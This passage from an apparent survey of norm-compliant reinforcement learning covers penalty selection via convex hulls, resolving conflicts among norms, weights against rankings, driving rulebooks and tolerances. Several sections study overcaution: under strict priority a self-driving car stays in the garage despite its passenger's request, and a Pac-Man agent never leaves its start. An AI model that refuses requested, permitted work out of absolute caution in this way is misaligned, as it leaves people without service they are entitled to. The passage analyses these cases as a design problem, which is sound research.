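| 4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

A guinea pig that likes only hay should go to location 1, one that likes only carrot to location 2, and one that likes both equally to location 3. No guinea pig should go to location 4, because one that likes hay enough to prefer location 4 to location 3 would do even better at location 1. If the four locations are points on a graph, the first three are corners of the outer boundary, called the convex hull, and location 4 lies inside it.

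Convex hull value iteration applies this test to policies. Ordinary value iteration stores one number for every action in every state. This version stores a set of vectors, each of which lists the totals for all objectives under one way of continuing. To update the set for an action, the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. For each state that could come next, it pools the vectors of all the actions available there.
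2. It discards any vector that isn't best for some choice of weights.
3. It combines the remaining vectors across the possible next states, weighting them by probability, and discounts the results.
4. It adds the reward and violations from the action itself.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains that once the sets stop changing, they contain the best Q-values for every choice of weights. Neufeld and colleagues compute only the part of the hull where every norm has a positive weight and the task reward has a weight of 1.

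Value iteration requires the transition probabilities, so whoever computes the penalties needs a model of the environment. Only the Q-learning that follows works without one, although Neufeld and colleagues present their approach as one for agents that lack a model. Barrett and Narayanan suggest that the same technique could work with methods that learn from experience, which might remove the need for a model.

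### Finding the smallest penalties

The computer now has a list of policies with their totals. It sorts them by the designer's ranking to find the target policy π*, then solves a linear program, which is a problem of minimising a sum under linear constraints:

minimise r₁ + … + r_N

subject to w · V(π*) ≥ w · V(π) + ε for every other policy π on the list, and rᵢ > 0 for every norm

Here V(π) is the list of totals for policy π, w contains the penalties followed by a 1 for task reward, and w · V(π) is the weighted sum. The small number ε ensures that the target wins instead of tying. The constraints need to hold only in states where the agent might start.

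Suppose the courier's highest-ranked norm is to deliver a parcel before noon, and the second is to stay off private roads. The van can reach the customer only by crossing one private road. Crossing another would let it pick up lucrative extra work on the way. Ignoring discounting, its options are:

| Plan | Late parcels | Private roads | Task reward | Reward minus penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
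| Stay at the depot | 1 | 0 | 0 | −12 |
| Cross one private road | 0 | 1 | 50 | −11 |
| Cross two private roads | 0 | 2 | 110 | −12 |

The ranking selects the middle plan, which delivers the parcel on time and uses as few private roads as possible. The penalty for a private road must be at least 61 for that plan to beat the third by at least 1 point, and the penalty for lateness must be at least 12 for it to beat staying at the depot by the same margin. The last column uses these penalties.

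Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues minimise the weighted total of the target policy's violations. When the target policy commits no violations, this total does not depend on the penalties, so minimising it does not favour small ones. Neufeld and colleagues minimise the sum of the penalties instead.

### Why the lower-ranked norm can need the larger penalty

In the van example, the more important norm has the smaller penalty. Delivering the parcel already earns the van 50 points, so the penalty for lateness only has to make up the difference between those points and the penalty for using one private road. The penalty for using a private road has to outweigh 60 points of extra work by itself. A norm's penalty therefore depends on both its rank and how strongly the task reward and the other norms favor breaking it.

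The same reversal appears in Neufeld and colleagues' main experiment. Once the merchant leaves home, its first priority is to reach the market before sundown, and its second is to avoid dangerous areas. The only way to the market goes through a dangerous area. With only the norm against danger, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. With both norms, it crossed that area and reached the market in time. It still avoided a second dangerous area, although the route through it had more resources.

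The algorithm set penalties of 15.5 for missing sundown and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The reason is probably the same as for the van, since the merchant already gains from going to the market to sell its goods.

The pacifist norms produced an even larger gap. This time the environment forced the merchant to keep moving towards the market, and the algorithm set penalties of 2.9 for entering a dangerous area and 67.7 for failing to unload during an attack. The ranking made no difference because the two norms didn't conflict. The merchant loses everything it carries when it unloads, so the penalty for refusing has to be large. Once it expects to lose its goods to bandits, a small penalty is enough to keep it out of dangerous areas. The merchant behaved as it had in 2024 with the hand-picked penalties of 5 and 120, which were about twice as large as necessary.

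Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' 2023 paper has a similar case. For a simulated car, they ranked safety first, then comfort, then reaching its destination. The car learned to avoid both pedestrians and bumpy ground with weights of 0.55 for safety and 0.75 for comfort. This is weaker evidence because a lower weight for comfort might also have worked. The target policy had no violations, so their linear program didn't favour small weights.

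These penalties therefore don't measure the importance of the norms, and they may not be suitable elsewhere. Suppose the courier sends its van, with penalties of 12 and 61, to a town where the only route to the customer crosses two private roads and earns 50 points. The van would score 50 − 122 = −72 points for driving and −12 for staying at the depot, so it would stay and violate its most important norm. Kasenberg and Scheutz's weights are harder to choose, but they keep their meaning when the robot moves to a different building.

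### Changing norms after training

Because the agent learns separate Q-values for each norm, a designer can switch a norm off by setting its penalty to 0 in the sum and switch it back on later. Neufeld and colleagues tested this with the ban on extracting wood. The permission to extract wood when the merchant has none came into force only after 15 time steps. The algorithm set the penalty for extracting wood at 88.1, and the permission had a reward of the same size. The merchant passed the first tree without touching it. It reached the second after the permission had started, took wood there, and obeyed the ban from then on.

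The designer may need to solve the linear program again after such a change, but doesn't have to recompute the convex hull. Changing the ranking doesn't require recomputing the hull either, because it already contains the best policy for every possible ranking. The computer only has to sort the list again and find new penalties. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) shows that different orderings of safety, comfort and reaching the destination lead to different behaviour in the simulated car.

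This flexibility has limits. If a city closes three streets during school hours, the van can take the closures into account only if it learned Q-values for that norm in advance. Switching a norm off also leaves the other Q-values unchanged, and these estimate what will happen if the agent keeps following its old policy. If the courier lifts the ban on private roads, the van may use one that it happens to reach. But without further training, it won't necessarily turn towards one several streets away, because its Q-value for that turn was learned for a policy of staying off the private road.

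Someone also has to specify when violations are permitted. Tulcan (2026) notes in *Built to Behave* that both kinds of normative bolt allow violations only as far as the normative system provides for them, and that no normative system covers every circumstance. Tulcan proposes a version that treats norms as arising from human values and allows a violation when those values justify it.

### The cost of the calculation

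Computing the two penalties for the merchant who must reach the market before sundown took about 2.5 hours on one processor core and up to 256 GB of memory. This is a lot for two norms on a small map. The other two cases were much easier to compute, and 16 GB of memory was enough.

The heavy computation comes from the convex hull. In the worst case, every policy is best for some choice of weights, and an environment with |S| states and |A| actions has |A|^|S| policies. Ten states with four actions each allow about a million policies. An automaton that doubles the number of states raises this to about a trillion.

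This may explain why the sundown case was so much harder than the others. With resetting, the automaton for an immediate obligation is always in its initial state when the agent acts, so it adds no states. A deadline needs at least one more state, to record that the obligation is pending. The merchant in this case was also free to wander, so it had more policies to choose from than the merchant that had to keep moving towards the market.

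Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues measured how the cost grows in an artificial grid world called WalkRoom. Each dimension of the grid is an objective, and the agent pays a penalty on that objective whenever it moves in that direction. With seven positions along each dimension, the average times were:

| Objectives | States | Time for the convex hull |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 5.8 seconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds |
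| 6 | 117,649 | 11.6 minutes |
| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours |

Sorting the policies and solving the linear program took under 0.02 seconds, even with seven objectives. Of the 64 combinations of grid size and number of objectives, 13 took longer than ten hours.

Computing the hull for seven objectives and more than 800,000 states took only about twice as long as computing the merchant's, which had three objectives on a small map. The two groups used different computers, but the comparison suggests that the number of norms is a poor guide to computing time. Barrett and Narayanan point out that the number of policies on the hull depends on the environment in a complicated way, so a designer can't easily predict that time.

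A designer has to do this calculation only once before training, unless the environment or the task reward changes, but Neufeld and colleagues describe it as very demanding. They also regard Q-tables as unsuitable for complex environments. In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues adapted the unranked bolts to deep Q-networks.

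## How each method settles conflicts among several norms

The normative supervisor settles conflicts by letting one rule defeat another. Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner uses weights, the ordered bolt uses a ranking, and the simplest alternative is to count every violation equally. These methods can resolve the same conflict differently, and the supervisor's ranking of rules leaves some conflicts unresolved.

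### Contradictions, dilemmas and contrary-to-duty obligations

Santos, Zahn and colleagues define a conflict in *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems* as a situation in which fulfilling one norm violates another. The simplest kind is a contradiction, where one norm requires what another forbids. Suppose a police officer waves the courier's van through a red light. The light requires the van to stop, but the officer's signal forbids it. Anyone can spot this conflict by comparing the two norms, without knowing the roads.

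In a dilemma, the norms don't contradict each other, but circumstances prevent the agent from obeying them all. Suppose the van is running late and must deliver a parcel before noon, keep to the speed limit and stay off private roads. It can arrive on time by speeding or by taking a private road, or it can obey both traffic rules and arrive late. The detection methods that Santos and colleagues survey would miss this conflict because they check norms two at a time, and the van can obey any two of these three.

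An agent with a contrary-to-duty obligation can still obey every norm by fulfilling the first duty. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, discuss a standard puzzle about a cottage. There must be no fence, but if there is one, it must be white. If the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence. Inland, an owner with a white fence violates one norm and an owner with a red fence violates two. By the sea, neither owner violates any.

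### Why superiority settles only contradictions

The superiority relation in defeasible deontic logic determines which of two rules prevails when their conclusions are opposite, such as "stop" and "not stop". If the designer ranks the officer's signal above the red light, the prover derives only the obligation not to stop, so the van violates no norm by driving on.

The superiority relation has no effect in the case of the late parcel. The three rules conclude "delivered", "not speeding" and "not on a private road". None of these negates another, so no rule can defeat another, and the prover derives all three obligations whichever rule the designer ranks highest. Neufeld hopes to solve this problem with weighted violations.

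The designer could add a permission to use private roads when no other lawful route would get the agent to its destination by noon. This permission would contradict the ban, so the prover could apply the permission. But the designer would have to foresee the dilemma, and using the private road would no longer count as a violation.

The same workaround does more harm in the fence puzzle. A designer could treat white fences as an exception to the ban, but Hatschka and colleagues warn that this loses part of the original obligation. An inland owner with a white fence would then be as blameless as one with no fence.

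*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of methods for automated driving, distinguishes exceptions from necessary violations. An exception may allow a car to cross a solid line to get past a stalled vehicle. Swerving into the wrong lane to reduce the harm of an unavoidable crash still breaks the law, but it is the lesser violation.

The distinction between a defeated norm and a dilemma matters for planning. Suppose an officer waves a van through a red light, and stopping at the light has a weight of 5 while obeying the officer has a weight of 20. A van that minimises violation penalties correctly drives on, but incurs a penalty of 5. If it plans ahead, it will avoid junctions where officers direct traffic, although driving through them is lawful. In a dilemma, this leftover penalty is useful because it can lead the van to set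 off earlier. Neufeld's 2024 violation count distinguishes the two cases by counting only violations of obligations that the prover derives. The defeated red-light rule therefore adds nothing, while each unmet obligation in a dilemma still counts.

Permissions are also difficult to handle with weights, because nobody can violate a permission and so giving one a weight has no effect. The designer must instead write the permission into the prohibition as an exception, or cancel the penalty with a reward, as the restraining bolts do. Hatschka and colleagues write the seaside exception into both fence norms, because otherwise a red fence by the sea would still violate the norm about colour.

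### Why any positive weights work for contrary-to-duty obligations

With any positive weights, a red fence inland receives a larger penalty than a white one, just as the brutal murder receives a larger penalty than the gentle one. If the ban on fences has weight w₁ and the norm about colour has weight w₂, the penalty is w₁ for the white fence and w₁ + w₂ for the red fence.

Ranking the two norms favours the white fence in either order. If the ban ranks first, the two fences tie on it and the norm about colour breaks the tie. If the norm about colour ranks first, it settles the choice immediately. The order doesn't matter because the owner of the red fence commits every violation that the owner of the white fence commits, and one more.

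The weights do matter if obeying the second duty breaks a third norm. Suppose the only white paint available is toxic, and a norm with weight w₃ bans it. An agent that already has a fence will paint it only if w₃ is smaller than w₂.

The table summarises the verdicts. It treats equal counting as a method on its own, without a superiority relation to remove defeated rules first.

| Method | Contradiction | Dilemma | Contrary-to-duty obligation |
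|---|---|---|---|
| Superiority relation | The stronger rule applies and the weaker one drops out | No verdict | No verdict |
| Equal counting | Tie | Fewest violations | Obey the second duty |
| Weighted cost | Violate the norm with the lower weight | Lowest total weight | Obey the second duty, whatever the positive weights |
| Lexicographic ranking | Violate the lower-ranked norm | Protect the highest-ranked norm first | Obey the second duty, whatever the order |

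If a tie remains, the agent can choose by task reward. In the late-parcel dilemma, each of the van's three options violates one norm, so all three tie when the norms are weighted equally, and the van picks the most profitable one.

### One grave violation or several minor ones

Suppose the van must choose between two routes, with no discounting or chance involved. On route X, it runs a red light, which has a weight of 10. On route Y, it crosses several private roads, each with a weight of 2. The ranking puts red lights above private roads.

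| Private roads on route Y | Equal counting | Weighted cost | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | X (1 against 3) | Y (10 against 6) | Y |
| 5 | X (1 against 5) | Tie (10 against 10) | Y |
| 6 | X (1 against 6) | X (10 against 12) | Y |

Suppose one route, X, runs a red light and another, Y, crosses private roads. Equal counting chooses X if Y crosses two or more private roads. Weighing chooses X only if Y crosses more than five, and ranking always chooses Y, however many private roads it crosses.

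Gasparini, Norman and colleagues (2016), in *Decision Theoretic Norm-Governed Planning*, argue against giving violations numerical penalties. Suppose the penalty for disclosing a "Top Secret" document is ten times that for disclosing a "Secret" one. They question whether disclosing ten secret documents is then as severe as disclosing one top secret document. In their model, a more severe violation outweighs any number of less severe ones.

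Hatschka and colleagues allow one obligation to outrank another, and they also allow several lesser obligations together to equal or outweigh a greater one. In an example they call Plato's dilemma, a woman has promised to meet a friend for dinner when her child has an emergency, and they rank helping the child above keeping the promise. If three lesser obligations together matter as much as a greater one, each can have weight k and the greater one weight 3k.

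This flexibility seems right, because some harms add up and others hardly do. A thousand secret documents might reveal more than one top secret document, and a strict ranking can't reflect that. But few people would think that avoiding enough missed dinners could justify leaving a child without help.

### When weights imitate a ranking

If outcomes are certain and the number of violations has a limit, large enough weights always give the same verdict as a ranking. Let mⱼ be the largest number of times the agent could violate norm j. It is enough that every norm i satisfies

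wᵢ > Σ mⱼwⱼ

where the sum covers all the norms ranked below i. To see why, take the highest-ranked norm on which two options differ. The better option has at least one violation fewer, which saves at least wᵢ. It may do worse on the lower-ranked norms, but the most that this can cost is Σ mⱼwⱼ, which is less than wᵢ.

For example, if the agent can violate each of three norms at most nine times, weights of 100, 10 and 1 are enough. A plan with 2, 0 and 7 violations has a weighted total of 207, and a plan with 1, 9 and 9 has a total of 199. Comparing these totals is the same as comparing their digits from left to right, as a ranking does. If the agent could violate the lowest norm ten times, those violations would add as much to the total as one violation of the middle norm, and the method would fail. For the van, weights of 10 and 2 match the ranking as long as no route has more than four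 private roads.

If the agent adds task reward to the same sum, each weight must exceed D + Σ mⱼwⱼ, where D is the largest difference in task reward between any two options. With a D of 60 and at most four private roads, a private road could have a weight of 61, and a red light would need a weight of more than 60 + 4 × 61 = 304.

This rule is cautious because it allows for combinations of violations and rewards that may not occur on any real route. The ordered bolt's linear program compares only policies the agent could follow, so it can find much smaller penalties.

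Neufeld and colleagues (2026) use a related result from Sherali and Soyster (1983). Weights that are successive powers of a number b reproduce the ranking for every b above some minimum. If each norm is violated at most M times, b = M + 1 is large enough, as in the example with weights 1, 10 and 100.

Neufeld and colleagues then choose a b smaller than a strict ranking would require, so that a large improvement on a lower-ranked norm can outweigh a slight worsening on a higher-ranked one. They also let norms share a rank, and therefore the same power of b. The researchers use these powers to score trained agents, not as the penalties themselves, and search for penalties that lead to a high score.

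The simple condition on weights relies on whole-number counts, which ensure that two options that differ on a norm differ by at least one violation. Expected counts can differ by much less. If one route has a 0.1% chance of running a red light and another has none, a weight of 10 adds only 0.01 to the first route's expected weighted count.

### What counts as one violation

A method needs a unit before it can count or weigh violations. Neufeld's 2024 definition counts unmet literals, such as "delivered", and Kasenberg and Scheutz count suspended time steps. The restraining bolts count how often an automaton reaches its final state, and violation enumeration language can count objects.

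The choice between these units can reverse a decision. Suppose the van carries two parcels, both due at noon. Under one plan, both arrive one step late. Under the other, one arrives on time and the other three steps late.

| Unit | Both parcels one step late | One parcel three steps late | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmet literal, added up over steps | 2 | 3 | Both slightly late |
| Suspended time step | 1 | 3 | Both slightly late |
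| Automaton reaching its final state | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Late parcel | 2 | 1 | One very late |

The first row is based on a separate obligation for each parcel, and the second and third on a single norm for the whole load. If each parcel had its own automaton, the third row would match the fourth. So the verdict depends on both the method and how the designer writes the norm.

The wording of the rules also affects the choice between the red light and the three private roads. Equal counting chose the red light because only one rule covers it. Suppose the traffic code instead had separate rules against crossing the stop line, driving over the pedestrian crossing, entering the junction and blocking other traffic while the light is red. Running the light could then violate four norms, and equal counting would choose the private roads, even though running the light would involve the same driving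 as before. Splitting the rule into only two would double the count but not change the choice.

Neufeld's 2024 definition prevents double counting only when norms require the same literal. The four red-light rules each require a different literal, so they would still add up to four.

Engesser and Ciabattoni add a weight for every violated norm on the designer's list, even when two norms require the same thing. The list can include both a conditional norm, such as "move right if an emergency vehicle approaches", and the plain obligation to move right that follows from it. A car that doesn't move right would then incur both weights for one failure. Their example avoids this double counting by listing only the conditional norms.

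A designer who splits a norm can divide its weight among the parts, so the four rules about the red light could each have a weight of 2.5. A ranking that places all four above the private-road rule would need no adjustment, because no number of private-road violations could outweigh a violation of any of the four.

### Priority levels with weights inside them

Designers can combine weights and a ranking in the same normative system. Hatschka and colleagues use answer set programming, as Adam and Eiter did for their policy fixes. They write each norm as a "weak constraint", which the solver may break for a penalty, and give it a level and a weight. The solver first minimises the total weight of broken constraints at the highest level, then moves to the next level down. Kasenberg's later planner combines priorities and weights in a similar way.

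The van minimizes red-light violations first and private-road violations second if the red-light norm is on a higher level. If both norms are on the same level, with weights of 10 and 2, it minimizes their weighted total, so one red-light violation counts as much as five private-road violations. A third norm could be placed on a level above both.

The designer can state which obligations outrank others, and a simple procedure then assigns each obligation a level. It starts at level 2 with the obligations that outrank no others, because level 1 holds constraints that discourage the solver from deriving needless obligations. It then sets these obligations aside, assigns level 3 to those that outrank none of the rest, and continues upwards.

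This procedure adds comparisons that the designer never made. Suppose the designer ranks red lights above private roads and hasn't decided how a ban on night-time noise compares with either. The procedure puts private roads and noise on level 2 and red lights on level 3. Red lights then outrank noise only because they outrank private roads.

### Ordering sets of violations by severity

Gasparini and colleagues also start from an incomplete ranking, but they use it to compare whole sets of violations. One set is more severe than another if it contains a violation v that meets two conditions:

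- The other set doesn't contain v.
- Every violation in the other set is either also in the first set or less severe than v.

By this test, the inland owner's red fence is more severe than the white one, because it adds a violation and removes none. Running a red light is more severe than using a private road. But running a red light and making noise at night can't be compared if the designer hasn't ranked them.

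The agent still needs a definite penalty for each set, so Gasparini and colleagues sort the sets into numbered levels. Sets that don't exceed any other set in severity get level 1. Every other set goes one level above the highest-level set that it exceeds. For the van, committing no violation is level 1, using a private road or making noise alone is level 2, and running a red light is level 3. Using a private road and making noise together is also level 3, because the pair is more severe than either one alone.

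The cost of a state depends on its level. Each level's cost is an order of magnitude larger than that of the level below, so no number of states at level 2 can outweigh one at level 3.

Here too, turning the incomplete ranking into numbers makes the agent prefer making noise to running a red light, although the designer never compared the two. If the choice is between running a red light and using a private road while making noise, the severity levels tie, whereas under Hatschka and colleagues' procedure the agent avoids the red light.

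### Rulebooks for driving

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) introduced rulebooks for automated driving, on the assumption that a vehicle may need to violate some rules "for a greater cause". Each rule has a numerical score for how badly an outcome violates it. The designer decides which rules take priority over others, and may leave some pairs unranked.

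*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) defines outcome x as at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-priority rule that x violates less. If the rule against running red lights has higher priority than the rule against driving on private roads, then driving on any number of private roads is better than running one red light.

*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) ranks avoiding collisions above using turn signals correctly, for example, but treats the safety of property and the safety of animals as incomparable. Suppose a car can either hit a dog or swerve into a garden fence. Each outcome is worse on one rule, and no higher-priority rule favours either, so the rulebook doesn't rank one outcome above the other.

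The designer's incomplete ranking of the van's norms leads to different choices under the three methods:

| Options | Priority levels | Severity levels | Rulebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light or private road | Private road | Private road | Private road |
| Red light or noise | Noise | Noise | No verdict |
| Red light or private road with noise | Private road with noise | Tie | No verdict |

The rulebook represents the designer's views most faithfully, but a car has to act even when the rulebook doesn't determine which option is better. According to *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), earlier work listed every complete ranking of the rules that fits the rulebook's incomplete one. If the same outcome is best under all of them, the unranked pairs of rules don't affect the choice. But ten rules with no priorities among them have more than 3.6 million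 possible rankings.

The 2021 paper instead sorts rules into classes of equal priority and ranks every class against every other. If the highest-priority class that two trajectories violate is the same, the car compares each trajectory's worst violation score in that class. Suppose one trajectory scores 5 on one rule and 0 on another, while a second scores 4 on both. The second is better because its worst score is 4 rather than 5. A weighted sum with equal weights would rank the first higher, because its total is 5 and the second's is 8. Putting two rules in the same class therefore doesn't settle how to trade one against the other.

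Strict priorities have a further problem when rules measure how badly an outcome violates them. If a top rule measures how far a car strays into a cycle lane, one extra centimetre can outweigh any number of violations of lower-ranked rules. A threshold avoids this by ignoring small differences. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) applies a yes-or-no test for each of its 25 rules at every time step. For example, a car violates the vehicle-collision rule if it comes within about half a metre of another vehicle, subject to a scaling factor.

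The right ranking of norms can also depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, sorts rules into groups such as safety, road compliance, progress and passenger comfort. An ambulance on duty may put progress above road compliance and drive against the flow of traffic. A fixed ranking would need an exception for this, or a different ranking for ambulances.

### Who supplies the order, and how to test it

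In all these methods, a designer supplies the order or the weights. The law provides some guidance, but often not in the form an agent needs. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) translates parts of the UK Highway Code into automatic checks. The Code gives more responsibility to road users who can do greater harm, so a van driver should take particular care around cyclists. This principle doesn't establish whether speeding is worse than missing a turn signal, or how many missed signals would be as bad as speeding.

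Engineers therefore have to fill in the gaps, sometimes with odd results. The rulebook with 25 rules puts vehicle collisions on level 9, traffic lights on level 7, and both yielding to cross-traffic and limiting jerky acceleration on level 1. Two other rules measure how closely the car follows a recorded trajectory, which isn't a legal or safety requirement.

The 2021 driving paper suggests that designers could share a basic, incomplete ranking and refine it for each jurisdiction, since many priorities are similar across states and countries. Regulators or courts could supply the refinements, because these involve judgements about law and public values that engineers have no special authority to make.

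Experiments with the merchant, the vacuum robot and Pac-Man test whether an agent follows the priorities researchers gave it, not whether those priorities are right. Gasparini and colleagues tried their method on simulated guards who intercept unauthorised boats, but they measured computing time and the cost of the resulting policies. To test the priorities, researchers would need judgements from people who know the norms, such as the legal professionals Governatori consulted about the Privacy Act.

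Researchers could ask traffic lawyers and experienced drivers whether running one red light is worse than using one private road, then two, then ten. If most people change their answer at around five, a ratio of about 5 to 1 would fit. If they never change it, a ranking would fit better. The parcel example could test the unit in the same way, since people who think one very late parcel is worse than two slightly late ones care more about time than about the number of parcels. Researchers could then check the chosen weights or ranking against cases they hadn't used to set them.

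Some judgements might fit neither weights nor a ranking. Under both methods, adding the same violation to two options can't change which is better. Suppose people think driving without lights is worse than speeding in daylight, but speeding becomes the worse of the two if the driver is also using a phone. No fixed weights or ranking for these three norms can produce both judgements. The designer would need a separate norm for the combination of speeding and using a phone.

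## Whether norms should take absolute priority over reward

The choice between weights and a ranking comes up again when norms compete with task reward. A large enough reward can outweigh a violation if the norm has a weight, but not if norms have lexicographic priority over reward (strict priority for short). Most of the learning methods described so far aim for strict priority, but in 2026 Neufeld and colleagues argued for relaxing it.

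### The case for strict priority

As Alcaraz points out, no fixed penalty can rule out violations if rewards have no upper limit. Multiplying the reward by 0 after a violation doesn't work either, because it would raise a reward of −10 to 0, and a second violation would carry no further penalty. An agent that gives norms strict priority over reward avoids both problems.

Strict priority also comes with an exact guarantee, which Neufeld proves in the 2022 paper. If some policy achieves the best possible normative total from every state, then an agent that picks the action with the best normative Q-value and breaks ties by task Q-value earns the most task reward that any such policy can.

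This assumes that the Q-values are correct, and that the task Q-values take into account that the agent will obey its norms later. It also covers only the finished policy. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that their algorithms converge to a lexicographically optimal policy for any number of ranked rewards, but they note that the agent may behave unsafely while learning.

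Decision theory provides a further argument, because strict priority violates only one of the four standard axioms for preferences among gambles. In 1947, von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy all four acts as if maximising the expected value of a single number. The axiom that strict priority violates, continuity, requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Hausner showed in 1954 that someone who rejects continuity but keeps the other three axioms acts as if comparing lists of numbers lexicographically, using each number only to break ties in the ones before it.

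*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends Hausner's result to sequences of decisions. It proves that, under standard assumptions, a single policy is best from every starting state and never needs to choose at random, just as with ordinary rewards. Maximising reward under a cap on expected violations loses both properties. It also requires the designer to know how low a cap the agent can meet, whereas an agent that gives norms strict priority reduces violations as far as it can without a cap.

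### The car that never leaves the garage

Neufeld and colleagues give a counterexample to strict priority. Suppose a self-driving car's highest-priority norm is to avoid collisions. Any trip carries some risk of a collision, while staying in the garage carries none. Under strict priority, the car therefore stays in the garage even when its passenger asks to go somewhere.

Suppose a trip on a quiet road earns 10 points and has a one-in-a-million chance of a collision. A faster road earns 12 points but has three times the risk. The table shows each road's expected reward minus its expected penalty for three finite penalties, and includes strict priority for comparison.

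| Penalty for a collision | Garage | Quiet road | Fast road | The car's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0 | 9.9 | 11.7 | Fast road |
| 5 million | 0 | 5 | −3 | Quiet road |
| 20 million | 0 | −10 | −48 | Garage |
| Strict priority | – | – | – | Garage |

With a penalty of 5 million points, the car will make a trip that earns 10 points as long as the risk of incurring the penalty is below one in 500,000. Under strict priority, it would stay in the garage even if the trip earned a billion points and the risk were one in a trillion.

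Lower-ranked norms also matter only when the options tie on every higher-ranked norm. The car would drive on the pavement, despite a lower-ranked norm against it, if that reduced the chance of a collision by one in a billion. Adding a norm that requires the car to take passengers where they want to go doesn't help. The car still stays in the garage if this norm ranks below avoiding collisions, and if it ranks above, the car accepts any risk of a collision that makes it more likely to arrive.

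The same problem explains why Pac-Man wouldn't leave its starting position in the experiment that Schiehl recounts.

Shakerinava and colleagues start from a "Safety First" axiom, which describes an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. Anyone who accepts the axiom for collisions has to accept that the car should stay in the garage. They concede that strict priority is appropriate only when objectives can't be traded off, which may be uncommon in practice. People accept some risk of a collision when they drive to the shops, so they evidently don't regard one as infinitely bad.

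A designer can avoid some of these problems by writing norms about conduct instead of outcomes. The car can't guarantee that it will never be in a collision, but it can stop at every red light and keep to the speed limit. If it can obey every norm with certainty on the road, staying in the garage doesn't reduce its violations, so it drives. This works less well for a norm such as keeping a safe distance, which the car may break because another driver cuts in.

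### Why no single weight works everywhere

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues proved that in a finite environment, a large enough weight gives the same result as strict priority, because only finitely many policies need comparing. For the car, any weight above 10 million is enough, since it can gain at most 10 points for a one-in-a-million risk.

But the same weight can fail elsewhere. Suppose a designer chooses a weight of 20 million and sends the car to a town where the quiet road has a collision risk of one in ten million. The expected penalty for the trip is now 2 points, so the car drives. Whatever the weight w, the car will drive for 10 points if the risk is below 10/w. The weight would have to be infinite to reproduce strict priority in every environment.

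With a finite weight, there is always some level of risk at which the car is indifferent between driving and staying, as the continuity axiom requires. Strict priority violates the axiom because it allows no such level. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed, so the difference matters most for an agent that will work in places its designer hasn't modelled. In the garage example, though, the finite weight has an advantage over strict priority, since most designers would want the car to drive when the risk is low enough.

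### When learned values almost tie

Strict priority lets reward decide only when actions tie exactly on violations. Learned Q-values rarely do.

Suppose the car practises 100,000 trips on the quiet road. There is about a 90% chance that it never has a collision. In that case, the Q-values for collisions are 0 for both the road and the garage, so the car chooses by reward and drives. If it has a single collision, its estimate for the road drops to −0.05 with a learning rate of 0.05. Each safe trip afterwards moves the estimate 5% closer to 0 without reaching it, so the car stays in the garage. Its choice depends on whether it happened to have a collision in training, though the risk is the same either way.

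Alcaraz describes a more general problem: two actions that are equally good under the higher objective may have estimates of 0.999 and 0.998 because training hasn't fully converged. A strict agent discards the second action, even if it earns far more reward. The choice then depends on noise in the estimates when it should depend on reward.

The usual solution is a tolerance like the one in Schiehl's agents, which treats actions within some distance τ of the best as tied. Skalse and colleagues prove that this leads to a lexicographically optimal policy if τ is greater than 0 but smaller than the smallest gap between the true values of any two actions. They admit that a designer generally can't know this gap in advance. For larger tolerances, they prove that the eventual loss on the highest-ranked objective is at most

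τ / (1 − γ)

because the agent can give up as much as τ at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, a tolerance of 0.01 could therefore cost as much as one whole violation over a run.

Schiehl's neural-network agents used a tolerance that rose from 0.1 to 1 during training. By the end, it equalled the penalty for eating the ghost, so the agents could have eaten the ghost if their Q-values had been exact. Four of the five never did, which suggests that the size of the tolerance alone does not predict behaviour well. Schiehl's table-based agent used a tolerance of 0.1% of the best value, which is zero when the best value is 0.

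A tolerance can also get the car out of the garage, but it treats risks differently from a weight. With a tolerance of 0.01, the car would accept a 0.9% chance of a collision for one extra point of reward, but it would refuse a 1.1% chance, however large the reward, if it could stay in the garage instead.

### A tolerance in π-NoCCHIO

The agent in Alcaraz's thesis, π-NoCCHIO, learns separate Q-values for reward and violations, and can choose actions with or without a tolerance. A component called the judge determines whether each action broke a norm, using arguments for and against applying the norm from models of stakeholders such as a taxi company and the police. For example, a norm forbids stopping on the road, but taxis are exempt unless there is a free parking space nearby.

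The version with a tolerance, called δ-lexicographic selection, works like the method of Skalse and colleagues, with δ in place of τ. Alcaraz illustrates it with three actions:

| Action | Violation Q-value | Reward Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 |
| b | −1 | 20 |
| c | −0.2 | 15 |

A strict agent chooses a. With δ set to 0.3, the agent keeps every action with a violation Q-value of at least −0.3, which rules out b. It then chooses c for its higher reward. Alcaraz also suggests setting the tolerance as a percentage of the gap between the best and worst values. At 10%, the cut-off here would be −0.1, so the agent would choose a again.

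Because the cut-off depends on the best available action, adding an option that the agent doesn't take can change its choice between two others. Suppose the agent can choose only between c and a new action d, which has a violation Q-value of −0.4 and a reward Q-value of 20. With δ at 0.3, the cut-off is −0.5, so the agent chooses d. If a becomes available too, the cut-off rises to −0.3, which rules out d, and the agent switches to c.

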